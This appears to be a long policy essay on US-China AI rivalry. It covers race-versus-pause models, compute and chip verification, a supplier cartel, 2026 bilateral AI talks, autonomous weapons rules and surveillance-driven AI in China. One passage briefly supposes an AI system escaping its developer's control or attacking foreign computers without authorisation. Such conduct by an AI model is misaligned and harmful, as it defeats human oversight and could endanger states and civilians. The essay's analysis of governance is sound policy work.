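The 15 percent risk comes from surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those surveys don't measure how much danger a race adds. If racing carried a 5 percent risk instead, the lowest C at which evenly matched states could agree to pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. A pause might also leave some risk. If that risk were 5 percent and racing still carried 15 percent, the lowest C would be 2.

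The model also ends as soon as one state has superintelligence, but the loser might build its own a few months later with fewer precautions, so a careful winner would not have removed the danger. And it treats each country as a single player. In the United States several companies are racing one another, so a government that wanted to pause would first have to stop all of them.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks signed by 28 countries, and Joe Biden's executive order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Public concern seems to have grown, but official policy has been less consistent. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

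The model is therefore more useful for showing when restraint is rational than for predicting whether it will happen. It shows that racing is not always a state's best choice, and why it matters whether rivals can check on each other. At a cost of 1, both states race, even though each would get 0.50 from a mutual pause and only 0.28 from a mutual race. If each could detect a violation quickly enough to respond, neither could expect to race alone for long, and the temptation to cheat would mostly disappear.

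### Checking that a rival has held back

An AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, but the chips that train it are much harder to hide, so most verification plans start with the chips. Under compute accounting, inspectors count chips as they leave the factory, track them to data centres, and check how much computation each data centre has done and for what purpose.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 of them could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would need 27 years for the same work, so an agreement could tolerate some missing chips. But if better algorithms tripled training efficiency every year, then after three years the same cluster could match that result in about one year. Any limit on computation would therefore have to tighten over time.

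A count of chips also doesn't show who is using them. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips abroad, and on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued new rules to restrict this remote access, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). An international agreement would need records of who rents the chips, and Beijing would have to accept them as part of a bargain rather than as a restriction imposed by the US.

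The chips themselves could do some of the checking. *Part III* of a series for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which could provide verifiable information about what the chip had done or limit what it would do in future. For example, the processor might certify that a training run had stayed below an agreed size. The device would disable itself if somebody tried to open the enclosure.

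Rivals would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a Chinese inspector would have good reason to fear something similar in an American chip. One solution is to put in two security processors, one from each bloc, and shut the device down if their outputs differ. The enclosure could also have two layers, one made by each bloc. Alternatively, the two sides could design the device together, and each would have to justify every choice to the other.

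Inspectors would also have to supervise production and test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. With 5,000 compromised devices the chance would be over 99 percent, but with 100 it would be below 10 percent. Sampling would be more effective against secret training of a frontier model, which takes many chips, than against model theft. Aarne and Petrie note that compromising a single device may be enough to extract a finished model.

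A government could still stockpile old chips without these guarantees before an agreement, or make more in secret. Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of factories, chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for violations as they do with nuclear weapons. They think a basic version could grow fairly quickly, but a very high degree of assurance would take longer. A crisis that suddenly persuaded both governments to pause might come before the hardware was ready.

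Such devices could also ease the information problem that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found. They could certify that a rival had kept to a limit without revealing how good its models were. A laggard then couldn't use that information to decide how many safety precautions to skip.

All of this gets harder as the two countries' chip industries separate. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that after the Shenzhen summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. As China's production grows, inspectors will have to follow two supply chains instead of one, and records from Nvidia and TSMC will cover a smaller share of the world's computing power.

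### The cartel proposal

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary arms control can work for AI. Their *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why it works for some technologies and not others by looking at how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see a great deal to catch a violation when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also deeply integrated, what they see will expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

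Limits on military AI are hard to verify without exposing secrets. A missile in a silo has an obvious purpose, but the same data centre can train both a medical model and a targeting model. An inspector with enough access to tell them apart might also learn how the country chooses its targets, or how its leading company trains its models.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest a cartel of states and firms that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. A cartel is a group of producers that agree to limit what they supply. Because few companies make frontier models or the chips for them, a small group could have a lot of influence. It might, for instance, refuse to supply chips for civilian use unless the customer kept military work on separate hardware in separate buildings. Inspectors could then confirm that a civilian data centre did no military work, without having to enter a military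 one.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, is a partial precedent. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and agreed on conditions for selling nuclear technology. But uranium enrichment never became part of everyday business the way AI has. Armed forces buy commercial AI because it is good and cheap, and separate systems would cost more and take longer to get.

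Members of a cartel would also be tempted to break it. If American firms refused a customer, Chinese firms could win the contract, and anyone can download an open-weight model without the members' permission. China and its leading companies would therefore have to join. Countries outside the cartel might see it as a way for two powers and a few firms to keep AI for themselves.

The cartel and the hardware guarantees could work together. With separate facilities, inspectors would need to see less, and guarantees on the chips could show that a facility was being used for its declared purpose. Neither would do much about military AI itself, which both governments would keep secret.

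### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks. The Lima statement on nuclear decisions followed six months later, but the Geneva talks didn't become a regular dialogue.

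The two governments tried again in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. The AI agreement left basic questions open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

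Economic officials lead the dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first round in September, and that the two governments were preparing the next round, due on 27 November, through their trade negotiations. This gives the talks senior backing and regular meetings, but disputes over tariffs and chips, which the same officials handle, could disrupt them.

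Trump made clear in September that the agreement didn't involve slowing down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the United States led by at least a year, and that a country in the lead has no reason to open its technology to its rival.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning should race only if it would accept more than about a 43 percent chance of catastrophe to avoid losing. Trump's advisers are unlikely to be that reckless. They more likely think the danger of racing is well below 15 percent, or don't see American AI companies as taking that kind of risk.

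Bessent has moved further towards cooperation, at least in what he says. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should also help prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but that the countries' interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

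Exchanging testing methods would be useful even without limits on AI. If both countries tested for the same dangerous abilities in similar ways, each could better understand what the other meant by a serious incident. They would also need a common set of tests before they could agree that a model was too dangerous to release.

Chinese officials accept the dialogue but want it to have a wider purpose. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI and called for a fair system of global governance centred on the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In late November, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should avoid technological barriers and overly broad ideas of national security, according to Elbalad News' *الصين*.

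The state newspaper China Daily made the same complaint about Bessent's speech in its editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026). It supports talks to prevent misuse of AI, but accuses the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-technology exports to China. The newspaper wants cooperation to come first and competition to stay within limits.

These texts offer talks and ask for fewer trade restrictions, but they don't offer to slow China's own AI. Beijing has not rejected a slowdown as bluntly as Trump has, but its October guidelines call for AI throughout the economy, and it has little reason to accept a pause that would preserve an American lead.

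### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not run major military operations by itself. Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement.

However, VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account calls on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention limits on military systems. The Czech article also raises the question of what human involvement would mean in practice. A commander might approve a whole operation or have to confirm every strike. Neither government has said which it means or how anyone would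 check compliance.

Even a sincere commitment might weaken in wartime. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for humans. He also said experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working these out together would be a modest task for the dialogue and would not require either side to reveal its weapons.

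The two countries kept competing around the time of the meeting. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports Bessent's view that the agreement would not affect the contest for AI leadership, and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States had issued its new rules on remote access to chips three days before the leaders met. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence.

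Some American politicians want much more restraint. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, responded to Wang's essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She does not speak for the government, and Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### How far a hotline is from restraint

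The Cold War offers a useful comparison. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". The hotline didn't restrict any weapons, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile roughly tripled over the next nine years.

Even so, some restraint came quickly. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on inspections.

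In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. They did not sign the first limits on their long-range missiles and missile defences until 1972. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, which still had more warheads, and neither side could expect to win by building more.

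The hotline showed that enemies could set up something useful together while still competing, but it didn't cause these treaties. Fear after the Cuban crisis, better satellites and the Soviet build-up probably mattered more.

The AI channel is at an earlier stage than the hotline was in 1963. The two governments have agreed to create it but have not published what it covers. The natural next step would be a promise like the one made in 1971. Each government could promise to warn the other if an AI system escaped its developer's control or attacked foreign computers without authorisation. This would address LaRoche's worry about accidents that look like attacks, and neither country would have to give up any part of its AI programme.

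Even then, the channel would work only if both sides kept it open. China suspended maritime safety talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Beijing might be most inclined to stop answering during a crisis over Taiwan, when an AI incident would be especially dangerous.

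A limit on AI itself is much further away. The first limits on missiles came nine years after the hotline, and many experts expect AGI in less time than that. Analysts can use satellites to find large data centres and estimate how much electricity they use, so the two countries could perhaps begin by limiting the size of new sites. To limit training, each government would have to let the other learn what the chips in its data centres are doing, and neither has offered that.

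## Whether moral limits on weapons cost democracies military strength

A state can also limit its weapons without any agreement, because its laws or its citizens' moral beliefs require it. If its rival doesn't do the same, the limit is an asymmetric moral constraint. Many people who build or command weapons fear that such constraints could cause democracies to lose a war.

### The argument at its strongest

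Alexander Karp runs Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Nicholas Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs. In their 2025 book *The Technological Republic*, they accuse Silicon Valley of building apps when it should have helped defend the country that made it rich. In April 2026 Palantir published a 22-point summary, *The Technological Republic, in brief*. In it, Karp and Zamiska write that free societies need hard power to prevail and that this century's hard power will depend on software. They assume somebody will build AI weapons, because America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about them.

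Palantir profits if people accept this argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* that Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took it on.

But people with nothing to sell have had the same worry. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, warned in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing than itself to delegate authority to machines. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, raised the possibility of an attack by an authoritarian regime with AI weapons that American forces might not be allowed to match, according to The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Prepared for Lethal Robotic Weapons Systems Unconstrained by Ethics?*

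Battles can magnify a small handicap. In a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units still fighting. Suppose two fleets of 1,000 drones meet, and one side's drones are 20 percent less effective because a human has to approve each shot. When that side has lost every drone, the other still has √(1,000² − 0.8 × 1,000²), or about 447. Development carries a similar risk, because a team that skips precautions can overtake a careful one. And if an autocracy wins, it is unlikely to preserve the limits that held its opponent back, so even people who care mostly about those limits have a reason to relax them.

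The argument has five premises:

- Democracies hold themselves to moral limits on weapons.
- Their rivals do not.
- The limits make armed forces less effective.
- The loss is large enough to affect who wins.
- Nothing that the limits bring makes up for it.

In their summary, Karp and Zamiska assert that rivals won't hold back but say very little about the rest of the argument. The political scientist Daniel Drezner complains about this gap in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, calling it "awfully high-schoolish" to argue that everyone else is doing it. He thinks a better argument would be that AI greatly increases military power, which he says might be true.

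### What the rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate. It doesn't require a human to approve every shot, though people often assume it does.

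Most autonomous weapons need realistic testing and the approval of senior officials, both before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks don't need the review if a human supervises them.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 without changing its core. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023), so the American limit is mostly procedural. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks for much the same reason.

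The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may soon be loosened. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December no new version was publicly known. CSIS wants to extend the directive to cover the software that chooses targets as well as the drones that hit them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds that people still can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

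Other parts of the Pentagon have moved faster. In a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It gives "our adversaries' own advances in AI" as one reason the armed forces may need completely autonomous systems, so fear of unconstrained rivals already shapes official planning. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. If so, the department currently limits its AI more than its rules require.

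Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply the whole military with drones and robots. It should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

The United States has also resisted international limits. Members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. In September 2026, American and Russian delegates removed several clauses from a draft text, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom, citing The Washington Post. One clause would have required a human to check targets identified by AI, and others would have required such systems to be predictable and reliable.

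In November, more than 100 states wanted to negotiate binding rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused even the word "negotiate" and that the United States helped to weaken the text. He favours a treaty, but AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* describes the same outcome, an agreement to "elaborate" by 2028 a possible accord that may not be binding. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which has more reason than most democracies to want no limits on its weapons, supported a protocol or was at least willing to accept one, LB.ua reports. Democracies disagree on this issue, and some of those with the most advanced weapons are the least willing to accept limits.

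China's position is less restrictive than it sounds. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning only autonomous weapons that have all five of these features: they are lethal, act without any human involvement, can't be switched off, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things beyond human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so China would give up almost no military strength under this ban.

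Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) disagree about how much decision-making to delegate to machines. In 2016 an article in a Chinese military journal predicted that battles would become too fast for the human brain and that machines would have to make most decisions. But Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, found that Chinese defence experts worried that AI systems were unreliable, easy to deceive and short of good data. The Communist Party also demands absolute control of the army, which gives officers a political reason to distrust weapons that act on their own. These practical concerns can slow deployment as much as moral ones.

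Russia fits the argument better. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports on a New York Times investigation of a drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators apparently steered the drone towards the station, and the drone's software then chose what to hit, probably some propane tanks.

The contrast between democracies that limit themselves and rivals that don't is much weaker than Karp and Zamiska suggest, at least between the United States and China. The United States has rules for approving autonomous weapons, and China seems to hold back where it doubts that the weapons work.

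### What democracies' record in war shows

Democracies have won a larger share of their wars than dictatorships have, which suggests that moral limits do not seriously weaken armies. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam studied wars between states since 1816 in *Democracies at War* (2002). Democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started, and dictatorships won 60 percent. Among states that were attacked, democracies won 63 percent of the time and dictatorships 34 percent. The gap remained after Reiter and Stam accounted for differences in military and industrial power. They think that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because voters punish defeat, and that soldiers from democracies show more initiative.

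Critics doubt that democracy explains these victories. Michael Desch argued in 2002 that many of the democracies won because they were stronger or had powerful allies. When Alexander Downes reanalysed the data in 2009, counting draws and putting states that joined a war later in a separate group, the democratic advantage was no longer statistically significant. But he found no democratic disadvantage either, though we would expect one if moral limits crippled democracies.

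Democracies have often broken their own moral limits in war, so these win rates don't show that they can win while keeping them. Downes's *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) examined wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found democracies at least as likely as autocracies to attack civilians, especially in long wars of attrition. Voters want victory and few casualties among their own soldiers, and attacking enemy civilians can look like a way to get both. Britain's blockade contributed to several hundred thousand civilian deaths in Germany during the First World War. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945.

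There is evidence that indiscriminate violence does not always backfire. In a 2009 study, Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it hadn't. Much of the shelling was close to random, partly because gunners were following schedules of harassing fire and some were drunk, so the comparison resembles an experiment. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. This was a short-term effect in a small territory.

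Other research by Lyall suggests that this kind of local gain doesn't determine who wins a war. In 2010 he compared democracies and autocracies that fought similar insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, and found that democracies were no more likely to lose. Democratic restraint can't fully explain this result, because France in Algeria and Britain in Kenya showed little restraint.

A foreign army may lose more support than a local one when it harms civilians. In 2011 Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 men in 204 Afghan villages, using indirect questions so that people could answer safely. Men who reported harm by NATO forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban did not increase support for NATO to the same degree. An American army fighting abroad therefore has a selfish reason to avoid harming civilians, even if the Taliban had less reason to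 do so.

### Submarines and gas

The Second World War tested two limits that most of the great powers had accepted. One collapsed almost immediately and the other mostly held.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, and a 1936 protocol confirmed the rule. Following it was dangerous because the submarine had to surface, where a gun could sink it, and give the ship time to radio for help. The United States had championed the rule, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

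Submarines, with less than 2 percent of the US Navy's personnel, then sank about 55 percent of the merchant tonnage Japan lost and helped cut off its oil and raw materials. They also killed many merchant sailors, and thousands of Allied prisoners whom Japan was moving in unmarked ships. Keeping the rule would have protected those people but given up much of this military gain. The United States depended much less on imports by sea, so Japan couldn't do comparable harm in return, and fear of retaliation gave Washington no reason to keep the rule.

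Poison gas caused over a million casualties in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all had large stocks in the Second World War but didn't use them against one another's armies or cities. Conscience can't explain Germany's restraint, because the Nazis murdered millions, many of them with gas. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly suspected the Allies had them too.

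Britain was not firmly committed to the ban on gas either. It planned to use gas on its beaches if Germany invaded in 1940, and in July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider using it against German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Italy used gas against Ethiopia and Japan used it against China, neither of which could respond with gas.

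Fear of retaliation only partly explains why armies refrained from using gas. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) argues that many officers disliked gas and had neglected to prepare for it, so their armies had less to gain from using it first. But promises not to use gas held best where breaking them would have hurt both sides.

A limit can also last because breaking it would bring so little advantage that nobody is much tempted to. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier, so they gave up very little.

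### The same limits in military AI

Legal review is an example of a limit that adds little delay. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes an October 2026 memorandum in which the Pentagon told its staff to approve defences against drones more quickly. The memorandum keeps legal and safety reviews, but the legal review should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. The services also no longer repeat a safety review if neither the system nor its use has changed. Ten days is about 2 percent of the 18-month schedule of even the fast-track Replicator programme. Much of the delay that people blame on ethics therefore comes from paperwork, which a government can speed up while keeping the review.

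A ban on releasing self-spreading AI agents into a rival's power grid would work more like the ban on gas. Suppose such an attack gains the attacker 3 units, and the same attack in reply does it 5 units of harm. If q is the chance of a reply, the attacker can expect to gain 3 − 5q, so it does better by holding back only if q is above 60 percent. The ban would survive between the United States and China if each could identify an attacker and strike back. It would give much less protection to a small country that couldn't retaliate. It would also weaken if agents became harder to trace, even if nobody's morals had changed.

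Defence against a drone swarm shows how a limit observed by only one side would weaken that side. Suppose 100 drones approach a base at 150 kilometres an hour and its radar detects them five kilometres away, giving the defenders 120 seconds. Their guns need one second for each target and hit 90 percent of the time, while a human needs five seconds to approve a shot.

| Rule | Drones the guns can engage | Drones that get through |
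|---|---|---|
| One operator approves each shot | 24 | 78 |
| Four operators approve each shot | 96 | 14 |
| One operator approves the whole engagement | 100 | 10 |

If one operator had to approve each shot, the defenders would probably lose the base. But they can add operators or let one person approve the engagement as a whole. That person would still decide when the guns are on, where they may fire and when to stop, and incoming drones are unlikely to carry civilians. In this case, a better rule removes nearly all of the military disadvantage. Directive 3000.09 already allows roughly that, so the United States doesn't have the limit described in this example, which is the one people most often use against moral limits.

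Against a swarm of 400 drones, about 314 would get through if four operators approved each shot, and about 297 if one operator approved the whole engagement. At that size, the shortage of guns matters far more than the approval rule.

Attack drones are a harder case. Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* points out that Russia's best defence against Ukrainian drones was to jam their radio signals. A drone that can choose its own target doesn't need the signal. If jamming cut off 70 drones out of 100 before their final approach, an army that required a human to confirm each target could use only 30. This could be a serious loss, since The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

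An army could regain some of the lost strength by letting the drones attack only tanks and artillery, in a marked area and for a short time. It would still give up attacks on soldiers in a village, where software might mistake a farmer for a soldier. That limit does reduce the army's strength, but it also protects civilians.

In Lanchester's model, an army whose drones are 20 percent less effective needs about 12 percent more of them to compensate, or 1,118 to match 1,000. A country with strong factories can afford that, but China has the advantage in many of the relevant industries. A democracy that wants to keep a moral limit that weakens its weapons may therefore need a larger defence industry.

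### What the limits can give back

Testing is the clearest case of a limit that can make a military stronger. A rival that skips testing may get its weapons sooner, but it will discover their faults in battle. From the first day of the war with Japan, American submarines were allowed to sink merchant ships without warning, but their main torpedo often ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode. The navy had hardly tested it with live warheads, and took until late 1943 to fix the main faults. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen.

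However, Just Security argues that a predictable system will be less useful than one that can invent tactics no human would think of. Its claim that armed forces had not yet widely adopted AI for fighting is out of date. Glavcom reports that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. But identifying targets quickly does not guarantee victory, and the trade-off between predictability and usefulness remains. Testing can show that a weapon works as its designers intended, but it is much less informative about a weapon that is valuable because it does things they did not expect.

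Treating prisoners humanely can also weaken an enemy. Reiter and Stam argue that soldiers surrender more readily to democracies because they expect to be treated well. In 1945 many German soldiers fled west to surrender to the Americans or the British rather than the Soviets. An army of machines that couldn't recognise or accept a surrender would lose this advantage.

Groen thought limits would also attract allies. He told reporters that "we actually gain tempo and speed and capability" by including ethics from the start, and pointed to a partnership of 16 nations with shared principles. He gave no measure of the gain, and the partnership would have had other reasons to form. But allies provide bases, data and soldiers, and a government whose voters oppose autonomous weapons will find it easier to fight beside an army that limits such weapons. Washington loses some of this advantage by its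 resistance in Geneva.

Engineers may also cooperate more readily with an army they trust. The evidence from Project Maven is mixed, because Google's staff forced the company to withdraw but the Pentagon found another supplier. The Pentagon would have more trouble replacing a company that makes one of the few frontier models. That is one reason its later contract dispute with Anthropic mattered.

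Johannes Thumfart, a researcher who writes on technology and democracy, goes further and proposes a "democratic offset", in which democracies gain a military edge by letting people challenge their AI. Developers would have to offer at least one alternative way of representing the same data. Soldiers would learn how a system reaches its recommendations so that they could refuse unlawful orders, and the system could warn them when an order seemed illegal. Thumfart expects varied opinions to expose errors that an army of obedient officials would miss.

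This is plausible at the design stage, when there is time to argue, but it would be too slow during a drone attack. Thumfart describes his ideas as philosophical speculation that researchers still have to test. One of his examples also weakens his argument, because Petrov, who doubted the false alarm of 1983, was a Soviet officer. Autocracies can have people who question machines, though they may encourage such people less, and Petrov received a reprimand for incomplete paperwork.

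### When a threatened democracy may suspend its limits

A few limits will weaken a democracy's military however cleverly it designs them. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer considers whether a democracy may ever break such limits. He normally forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, even if they would shorten a war, but he allows an exception for a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Churchill. The danger must be imminent and far worse than an ordinary defeat, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people, and there must be no other way to avert it.

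Walzer's main case is the British bombing of German cities. After the fall of France in 1940, Britain faced Nazi Germany without another great power on its side, and its bombers were almost its only means of attack. Walzer thinks attacks on cities might have been defensible then, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Germany no longer seemed likely to win. Most of the German civilians killed by British bombs died after that point.

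The case also shows how hard it is to know whether breaking a limit will help. In August 1941 an official British study found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked a target had come within five miles of it. Bomber Command could do little to end the emergency at its height, and it became able to destroy whole cities only after the emergency had passed.

Some philosophers reject the exception. Tony Coady objects that if states may kill innocent people to save their communities, it is hard to explain why a threatened group without a state may not do the same. He also fears that leaders will claim an emergency far too often. Walzer accepts that leaders who use the exception do wrong and must bear the guilt, but guilt may not restrain a leader who is sure the country's survival is at stake.

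The AI race isn't currently a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense, because the United States is ahead and nuclear weapons still protect both sides from conquest. If a rival were weeks from a decisive strategic advantage and meant to use it for conquest, the danger might be extraordinary and imminent enough to qualify. A government would still have to show that breaking a particular limit would help. It might have a case for using a less discriminating weapon against an invasion, but a much weaker one for rushing out an untested AI, because losing control of the AI could destroy the community it was trying to save.

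Democracies can relax most of the disputed limits without invoking Walzer's exception. Letting a gun fire automatically at incoming drones, for example, sacrifices no innocent people, so a democracy can change that rule through ordinary politics. The exception matters for weapons that will predictably kill civilians whom a slower or more careful weapon would have spared.

A supreme emergency may also never end. Britain's lasted about a year, but Walzer thought that nuclear weapons had made the condition permanent, with states threatening every day to kill millions of civilians in order to prevent a war. An AI race could also make it permanent, since a rival's next model is always only months away. Leaders who treated each new model as an emergency would never have to restore the limits they had suspended.

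## Whether freer use of data and surveillance gives autocracies an edge in AI

Democracies limit how armies may fight and what governments and companies may do with personal data. AI learns from data, so a state that ignores its citizens' privacy might build better AI than one that respects it.

Some people fear that surveillance and AI progress reinforce each other in autocracies. In their account, the police in a Chinese city install thousands of cameras to identify protesters and hire a company to recognise the faces. The company trains its software on the footage, and can then sell better software to shops and banks as well. The police buy the improved version and get better at stopping protests, which makes the regime more secure and leads to more orders. If all of this works, repression helps pay for technical progress, and democracies can't match that progress without watching their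 own citizens just as closely.

### Evidence from facial recognition

Economists have tested most of this loop with Chinese records. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats with police purchases of facial-recognition AI and with the software that 7,837 companies had registered with the government. Police in places with more unrest bought more of this AI in the following quarter, and also more cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs.

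It is harder to find out whether the AI reduces unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which police can't control. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affected whether a given place had unrest too. The economists checked whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where police already owned more AI.

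A stock of police AI one standard deviation above the average cut the effect of such weather by a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by more than half. AI that schools, banks and hospitals had bought made no clear difference, so better local government in general doesn't seem to explain the result. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, though, and the data fit anything from roughly no effect to a cut of about half. Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't mean that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

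The companies also gained. After its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company released about 10 more software products over two years, an increase of 48.6 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts were also more likely to start exporting.

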